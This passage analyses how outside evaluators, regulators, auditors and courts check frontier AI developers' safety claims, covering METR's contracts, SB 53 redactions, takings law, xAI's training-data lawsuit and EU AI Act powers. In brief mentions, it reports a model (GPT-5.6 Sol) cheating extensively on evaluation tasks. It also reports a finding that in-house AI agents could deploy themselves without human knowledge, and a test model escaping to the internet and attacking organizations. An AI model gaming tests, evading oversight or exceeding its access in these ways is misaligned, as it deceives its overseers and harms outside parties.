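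The developer's power over publication was clearest in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It instead judged from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond its competitors.

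| METR's publication | Developer's power over the text | What METR reported changing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Cuts to checklist details, reasoning extracts and context on an interim report |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Less revealing wording of one minor point |
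| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | No change to conclusions or tone |

The developers changed little in these five texts, and the May review shows that Anthropic allowed strong criticism. But the table could not include a review that a developer had vetoed, or show what an evaluator left out because it expected the developer to object. Anthropic reduced the first problem by letting METR say publicly that both 2026 reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wanted future contracts to let developers redact text but not block publication, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded staff in an agreement announced that October.

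METR has also published unwelcome findings from work with several developers at once. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate a risk assessment covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the public finding that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment without human knowledge. Each company also received a private report, which the public can't compare with the published one.

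### Protection for whistleblowers

An evaluator who sees something alarming can sometimes report it despite an NDA. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), individuals are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that person under federal trade secret law.

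The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, other evaluators or the public. It also requires a suspected violation of law, which is a serious limit because a company may be able to release a dangerous model legally. The text grants immunity under trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so a person who signed an NDA may still have to defend against a contract claim.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't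 have to suspect a crime. Reports may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

SB 53 protects only those employees of an AI developer whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator who works for an organization such as METR must rely on the federal trade-secret immunity instead. Neither law lets the employee or the evaluator publish evidence of a danger.

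### Does secrecy pay for innovation?

The economic case for letting developers refuse outside checks runs as follows:

1. It costs a lot to discover how to train a better model, and much less to copy the method.
2. If rivals can copy its methods, a developer earns less from research and does less of it.
3. Secrecy prevents copying better than the alternatives do.
4. Showing evidence to outside checkers would pass the secrets on to rivals.

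The claim about costs is hard to dispute for training methods, since one sentence about what worked can save a rival months of experiments. The claim about incentives is less certain, because a developer may earn enough from a lead of a few months to justify the research. Secrecy also makes research more expensive when companies have to repeat each other's failed experiments.

Developers have a better case for preferring secrecy to patents. A patent would reveal to every competitor how the method works, and the owner would struggle to prove that someone was using it on a private server.

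The last step is the weakest, because a confidential check gives information to the checker without revealing it to competitors. Under US law, a secret's value depends on its being unknown to people who could profit from it, and METR is a nonprofit that doesn't sell models. In testimony to Congress published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member argued that the government has a national security interest both in protecting leading companies' trade secrets and in monitoring what they build. The witness didn't think these interests had to conflict.

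Developers can reply that evaluators leak secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

METR (2026) describes elaborate precautions for protecting confidential information. It has six levels of secrecy, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," even when everyone in the conversation knows which one it is. New staff practice answering awkward questions. These rules also limit what the public can learn. Outside official communications, METR asks its staff to avoid blanket statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability,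 so the people with the best evidence have to be unusually guarded in public debate.

Evaluators may also change employers. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, facts that an employee memorizes at work can be trade secrets, so an evaluator who joined a rival could not lawfully hand over a training method from memory. But people may generally take their skills and experience with them, and they cannot choose to forget that an approach failed. A developer might never be able to prove that a former evaluator had used such knowledge to steer a rival's research.

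Because of the risk of leaks, developers can reasonably limit how many evaluators see a training method, and perhaps make them wait before joining a competitor. But developers run the same risk with their own researchers, who know far more and also change jobs, so it's a poor reason to refuse all evaluators. Developers also don't need to veto an evaluator's conclusions to protect a training method. They can delete the details of the method, and a rival can't copy anything from a finding that the evidence doesn't support a safety claim.

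## Redactions in public safety disclosures and the constitutional protection of secrets

A state can order a developer to publish safety information even if no evaluator has signed a contract. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Developers may redact these documents before publishing them.

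### What developers may cut

SB 53 lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 gives no official an automatic right to read the deleted passages and sets up no procedure for contesting redactions. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, seeking penalties of up to $1 million for each. The attorney general could presumably argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary, and the evidence should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the attorney general would have to suspect an improper redaction without having seen the deleted text.

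In September 2025, Hattingh examined draft transparency bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. The table compares California's final text with the New York and Illinois drafts.

| | California's SB 53, as enacted | New York draft, 2025 | Illinois draft, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for a cut | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Included trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | Included the same four grounds |
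| Justification owed | A description and a reason, as far as the secret allows | Same | Same |
| Who could see the full text | Nobody by automatic right | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request | The attorney general, on request |
| Way to contest a cut | No set procedure | No set procedure | No set procedure, but a yearly outside auditor would check compliance with the redaction rules |

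The New York and Illinois laws may not have kept every feature of these drafts, since legislatures often change bills before passing them. Illinois did keep a yearly outside audit in its final law, SB 315. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) notes that New York kept the exemption for trade secrets.

Hattingh had two main criticisms of the drafts, and both still apply to California's law. A developer may redact a genuine trade secret even if readers need it to understand a catastrophic risk. It may also redact material that is only arguably a trade secret, because nobody has to test the claim. Hattingh doubted that an auditor would solve the second problem, since the developer would choose the auditor and resolving a trade secret dispute takes evidence and argument.

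Developers sometimes mislabel a redaction, as METR found when it read the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reader of the public version could not have noticed the mistake.

### A redacted safety test

Suppose a developer publishes this invented account of a test for help with biological weapons:

> We gave the model [redacted] tasks on [redacted]. It completed 30% of them using [redacted]. Our danger threshold is 50%. We made these redactions to protect public safety and trade secrets.

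The three cuts differ a great deal in how easy they are to defend and in what they cost the reader.

| What the developer cut | Best reason for the cut | What the reader can't judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject of the tasks | A list of the hard steps in making a weapon could help an attacker | Whether the tasks measure dangerous ability or textbook biology |
| The method for getting the model's best work | A rival could copy a good method | Whether the testers tried the model at full strength |
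| The number of tasks | Hard to think of one | How much chance could have affected the score |

The uncertainty in this result depends heavily on the number of tasks. If there were 10 tasks, the model completed three. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could then be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so its real ability could be well above the threshold. If there were 200 tasks and the model completed 60, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%, entirely below the threshold. This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the relevant work, an assumption that favors the developer.

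A reader of the redacted version can still see that the developer has committed to a score and a threshold. In California, SB 53 gives that commitment some force by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. The developer therefore probably reported the 30% test result honestly, but the reader can't tell whether it is good evidence that the model is safe.

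The developer could fix much of this without publishing a secret. It could restore the number of tasks and say in general terms how long the testers worked and whether the model refused any tasks. It could also let an outsider read the full text and report whether the redactions change the conclusion. METR did such a review for Anthropic, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

### Two proposed changes to the redaction rules

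Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception to the trade secret exemption. A developer could not withhold information as a trade secret if publication was necessary to "reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks," or about how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the same information for another reason, such as public safety. A legislature could also specify information that is always exempt, such as model weights.

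In the hypothetical test, this exception would probably restore the number of tasks, and it might also restore the testing method if readers could not judge the score without it. The subject of the tasks would stay hidden because it was redacted to protect public safety.

The other proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish the revised document. Similar procedures exist for hazardous chemicals under federal law and for fracking in several states. The federal chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

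One objection to the exception is that it might rarely apply. Unless someone contests a redaction, the exception takes effect only when the developer itself decides that a secret is indispensable to the public, that there is no other way to convey the point, and that there is no other ground for the redaction. Hattingh rightly presents this as a light burden on companies, but it leaves the decision with the party that least wants to publish.

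Developers might also respond by writing vaguer documents. Hattingh notes that they would keep considerable freedom over what to include. A company that never writes down its testing method has nothing to redact, and its readers know even less because they can't see that anything is missing. The exception would work better in a law that specifies which facts developers must report.

A procedure for contesting redactions would require the attorney general's staff to understand both the tests and the market for AI models, and a long dispute could outlast the model. An official could reduce the delay by reviewing only redactions that affect a developer's main safety conclusion.

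Hattingh considers the exception more important than the contest procedure, because it would set expectations about how the law will treat AI secrets. For California, the contest procedure looks more urgent. SB 53 already allows only necessary redactions, and enforcing that limit would remove redactions like the hidden number of tasks, even without the exception. Hattingh concedes that an exception might change little if nobody could challenge a company's claims.

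The most serious objection to the exception is that a developer could argue the state was taking its property in violation of the Constitution. In a commentary, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls the trade secret provisions in other transparency laws a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of lawsuits. An exception would weaken that safeguard against lawsuits.

### Why forced publication may be a taking

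The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. The rule binds the states as well as the federal government. Lawyers apply it to a disclosure law in these steps:

1. A trade secret is property. The Supreme Court held this in 1984.
2. Publication destroys it, because the information is no longer secret.
3. A court decides whether that loss counts as a "taking." The owner has two ways to show that it does.
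4. If it does, the government owes compensation. A court may block the law if the state has provided no way to pay.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) explains the two routes in step 3. A regulation is a taking in itself, or "per se," if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset a reasonable investment-backed expectation, and the character of the government's action.

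An investment-backed expectation is what the owner could reasonably count on when it spent money to develop the information. This factor often decides the case, so it matters a great deal when the government promised confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the leading decision on trade secrets, the Supreme Court reached different results for the same kind of data depending on when the company had submitted it.

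Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on the safety of its pesticides before it could sell them. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to publish much of this research and to consider it when another company applied to sell a similar product. Monsanto sued, and a trial court blocked the new provisions. The Supreme Court then divided the data into three groups, based on when Monsanto had submitted it.

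| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy at that time | Could Monsanto claim a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 22, 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | It promised secrecy for trade secrets that the company marked as such | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto did not get fair payment |
| After September 30, 1978 | It told companies how the EPA could use and publish the data | No |

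For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and could decide whether to accept them in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide. For the earliest, it noted that pesticides had long been regulated and of public concern, so a company could not assume that the government would keep its information secret indefinitely.

The Constitution forbids taking property without payment, but Monsanto still had ways to get paid, so the Court threw out the trial court's order blocking the law, and the provisions stayed in force. The statute sent disputes over payment from rival applicants to arbitration. If that left Monsanto short, it could claim the rest from the federal government. Commentators sometimes misstate this outcome. Hattingh, for example, wrote in 2025 that the Court "struck down" part of the law.

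A state that provides no such remedy is in a weaker position. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit invalidated a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand. The law allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health, but it did not provide a way to compensate the companies.

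The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. According to Musser, one thought it was a per se taking because publication would wipe out the property. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. Massachusetts had never promised to keep the ingredients secret, but the companies expected secrecy because the law had long allowed them to maintain it.

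Because of this case, Hattingh wants AI laws to include a public-interest exception now. If developers redact whatever they call a trade secret for ten years, they can later argue that they invested in reliance on that freedom. An exception written today would put them on notice, as the 1978 pesticide law did for Monsanto. It would give the state much less protection against claims over secrets that developers already have.

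*Philip Morris* does not bind courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). That law lets the state publish information that a drug company claims as a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The ruling helps the case for Hattingh's exception, although drug companies have been heavily regulated for much longer than AI developers have.

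Musser suggests ways for legislators to lower the risk. A law could make disclosure to the government a condition of a license without promising to keep the information secret. Some scholars think this defeats a takings claim, while others object that the state may not make a company give up its property to get a license. A law could also send disputes about payment to arbitration, as in *Monsanto*, so a court would have less reason to block the whole statute. Musser adds that legislators could sometimes set a performance standard instead of demanding disclosure. That avoids publishing secrets, but someone still has to check whether the model meets the standard.

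### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The first major test for AI developers concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used for training. The law lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. A developer must cover:

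- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them
- how the data serve the system's purpose, what types of data points they contain and roughly how many
- whether the data include personal information, consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data
- when it collected the data and when it first used them

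The law applies to systems released since 2022. It exempts some systems used for security, aircraft or national defense. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The next day it published a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit.

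xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that competitors who learned which sources it used would immediately acquire them. It described its precautions, including confidentiality agreements for all employees and limiting dataset access to those who need it. It also argued that consumers care how well a model performs and have little use for technical facts about its data.

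For its takings claim, xAI relied partly on *Monsanto*, which calls the right to exclude others "central to the very definition" of a trade secret. Because a law that forces publication ends that right, xAI argued that the law was a per se taking or, alternatively, a taking under *Penn Central*. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won a per se claim over a trade secret, and in *Philip Morris* only one judge, not a majority, accepted the theory.

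Hattingh also doubted that a high-level summary would expose anything valuable. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without explaining how. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries to comply with the law, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing its methods, though it doesn't prove that xAI has nothing to lose.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. xAI had standing to sue because it had only partly complied with the law and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals."

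The takings claim failed at the first step because xAI had not identified the property at stake. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company argued that differences between datasets matter but never said that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, so a more specific claim might succeed later.

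Under this ruling, a company that goes to court has to identify its secret in enough detail to separate it from general knowledge in the field. SB 53 requires only a general description of what a developer redacts from a safety report. A procedure for contesting redactions could require detail closer to the court's standard, which the developer would give to the reviewing official in confidence.

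On vagueness, the judge found that the list of topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough at this stage. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset," but it used the word easily throughout its own complaint.

The free speech claim came closer to success. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that a court might apply to a law that forces a company to publish information:

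| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | It can go either way |
| *Zauderer*, for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

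Bernal applied *Central Hudson* to the training data summary, which he treated as commercial speech because it helps people compare products. He thought the disclosures might well be factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has mostly limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

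### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief, filed in May, argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity" and that the judge had relied on speculation that the state might later prove more, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI has a point, since *Central Hudson* makes the state justify its law. But a company that wants an injunction before trial must show that it will probably win, and an undeveloped record makes that difficult.

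California replied in July that helping consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech," as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Outside groups filed briefs supporting the state, and one of these, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), compares the summary to an ingredient label and urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. The comparison works well for free speech but less well for takings, because the companies in *Philip Morris* won protection for their ingredient lists.

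Other supporters focused on safety. In a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers and two AI policy groups warned that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination," where test questions end up in the training data and a model can score well from memory. CAIDP, one of those groups, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against AI help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so.

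AB 2013 would help only a little with these problems. A developer might publicly report that it removed hazardous biology papers, but the law doesn't require the developer to disclose the data or the filtering code, which an independent checker would need to verify the claim.

Disclosing more detail could also create risks. Musser warns that even high-level facts about how a company collects data can help attackers plant harmful material where the company will find it. But Hattingh points out that outsiders need information about sources to assess that danger. A state could resolve this by sending sensitive details to a regulator and publishing only a general summary.

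CAIDP expected the Ninth Circuit to rule later in 2026. A narrow ruling for xAI on trade secrets would affect few other laws. A broad ruling on free speech, however, could threaten SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for an advocacy group that supports California told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low," but that a win could have tremendous consequences.

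Safety disclosures may be even more vulnerable to the free speech argument than training data summaries, because a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is largely a judgment, while a list of data sources is mostly factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. They cite a Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products pose to children, partly because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content. SB 53's redaction clause doesn't remove this problem, because a company that can redact its trade secrets must still publish its opinion of the risk.

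## Confidential access for regulators, auditors and courts

A legislature can have a developer's claims checked without making the evidence public, by requiring the developer to show it to a few people who are forbidden to pass it on. The developer can't simply refuse this compelled confidential access, whereas it can refuse when METR asks for a contract. Most of the takings argument that xAI made against California also doesn't apply, because a trade secret remains secret if only a regulator has read it.

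Four existing or planned systems work roughly like this.

| System | Who sees the secret evidence | What the public gets | Who can contest the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Whatever the Commission decides to publish | The developer |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires | A summary and a redacted report | The state attorney general can sue the developer, but there is no set way to contest an audit |
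| US court discovery | The opponent's lawyers and approved experts | Unsealed filings, and testimony if there is a trial | Both sides, including on appeal |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a national regulator approves | The research results | Other researchers, if they get the same data |

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, reproduced by Springlex, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger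 from the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, model weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs, as part of an evaluation. The Commission can ask for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. METR had no legal right to any of this access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

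The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, or learn which ability worries the Commission. But without logs, the developer would find it harder to notice an evaluator misusing the model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer, or with another AI company, in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned by working with the developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such people, but the developer may object to an expert it thinks doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

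Everyone involved must keep the developer's secrets. *Article 78*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's confidentiality rule, protects trade secrets, "including source code." It allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the developer against theft, but a later investigator who doubts the Commission's conclusion may have no data left to recheck.

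Unlike US law, the confidentiality rule makes an exception for the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest. An expert who exposed serious wrongdoing might therefore have a defense, even after going to the press. Relying on it would be risky, because the experts must also obey a separate duty of professional secrecy in the EU's founding treaties.

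Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, however, it has more control over secrecy claims than California does under SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the same regulation, shows how this works:

1. The Commission can make a company justify each secrecy claim, document by document, and briefly describe every passage it wants to hide.
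2. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets.
3. The Commission can decide to publish information anyway, either because it isn't really confidential or because a higher interest requires publication.
4. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can overrule it in a reasoned decision.

This is close to the procedure for contesting redactions that Hattingh proposed for American states.

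The accused developer has good opportunities to defend itself. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, provided they don't share it with the developer's own staff. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. Nobody else can see the file, including scientists who think the Commission has been too lenient, rival companies and victims of the model.

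### Terms for evaluators under the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. They propose levels of access to clarify it.

The code is more precise about publication. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain publication rules. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, though it may take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the danger. These terms are much better for the public than the contracts that allowed Anthropic and OpenAI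 to block METR's text altogether. But they cover testing after release, when the developer has already decided the model is safe enough to sell.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Commission may first use its powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case concerns the Hugging Face attack. In the Anthropic case, one of the company's models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson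 confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defense, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service." It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. According to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Both incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

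Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the testing exemption more narrowly, as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On this reading, the Act may apply once employees start using a model for their work, even if no customer ever sees it. The case against OpenAI would then depend partly on whether the prototype was only being tested or employees were already using it for their work.

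Even this reading leaves the Commission with difficulties. The Act defines putting a system into service to include a company's own use "in the Union," which may not cover use in California. Apollo Research, the evaluator where Pistillo works, also notes that the legal position of general-purpose models used only inside a company remains uncertain.

The Commission's better argument is probably that developers must manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. That argument works for a model that later goes on sale. It could also apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU at the time of the attack. It is weaker for a prototype that OpenAI never sold.

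If the exemption covers these incidents, Europe's strongest inspection powers won't apply to models still in testing, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Investigators will then have to wait for an invitation, as METR did.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois uses private auditors instead of a regulator. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer may limit note-taking, forbid copies and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

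The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions." The report must describe any material departures from the law and the kinds of information the auditor read, and it must assess the developer's internal controls. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version. The auditor, a private firm chosen and paid by the developer, will therefore see more than the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties start at up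 to $1 million and rise to $3 million.

The audit checks whether the developer obeyed the law, not whether its model is safe. If a developer claims that its model falls below a biological weapons threshold, the auditor could check that the developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. The same section of the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should arguably also compare the published score with the internal one. But the section makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it does not require the auditor to rerun any tests.

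A yearly schedule suits some claims better than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, estimate that findings about a model's abilities go out of date fastest, while findings about who can stop a release last longest. They also cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases, which would mean about three new models from a developer between audits. Illinois will probably learn more about company practices, which outsiders can hardly check today, than about any particular model.

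### Proposals for federal evaluators

Some members of the US Congress would rather have the government do the checking. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request.

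A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for future fees, and one based at the company could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a week before release. But the government would have to find people who can do this work, and AI companies pay far more for the same skills. An evaluator who hopes to join the company later may also be as lenient as an auditor who wants to be rehired.

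### Inspection in a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company usually can't withhold evidence just because it is a trade secret, but the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see it. The most sensitive material often goes only to the other side's outside lawyers and named experts, and the company can object to an expert in advance.

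In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would make the data available at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Reviewers had to show identification and sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. OpenAI could let them take notes on a computer it provided, and its representatives would supervise while the reviewers copied their notes at the end of the day.

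These conditions are uncomfortable, but the people in that room could see data that no published evaluation of an OpenAI model mentions anyone seeing. They also worked for an opponent of OpenAI who wanted them to find evidence against it, so they had no reason to protect their relationship with the company.

The inspected company may still control the equipment, so an inspector who can't keep a copy can lose days of work through the company's mistake. In a separate case against OpenAI, lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines, but said they had no reason to think this was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and original file names, so the newspapers couldn't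 use it to show where their articles had gone. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had asked for.

Judges can also notice when an answer is implausible. In September 2026, copyright plaintiffs told a California federal judge that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, in its training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes the judge as saying this "seems rather fanciful to me." The judge's doubt doesn't prove that Meta left anything out. But unlike a reader who doubts a system card, a judge can order a company to search again and punish it for refusing.

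Discovery has two serious limits for checking safety claims. It covers only evidence relevant to the lawsuit, so an expert who came across hazardous virology while searching training data for novels couldn't use that finding in a safety report. Most cases also settle, in which case the experts remain bound by the protective order and the public may never learn what they found. If a case goes further, US courts presume that the public may read the filings a judge relies on, although a company can ask the judge to seal its trade secrets.

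### Approved researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives academics access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The rules for requesting non-public data took full effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

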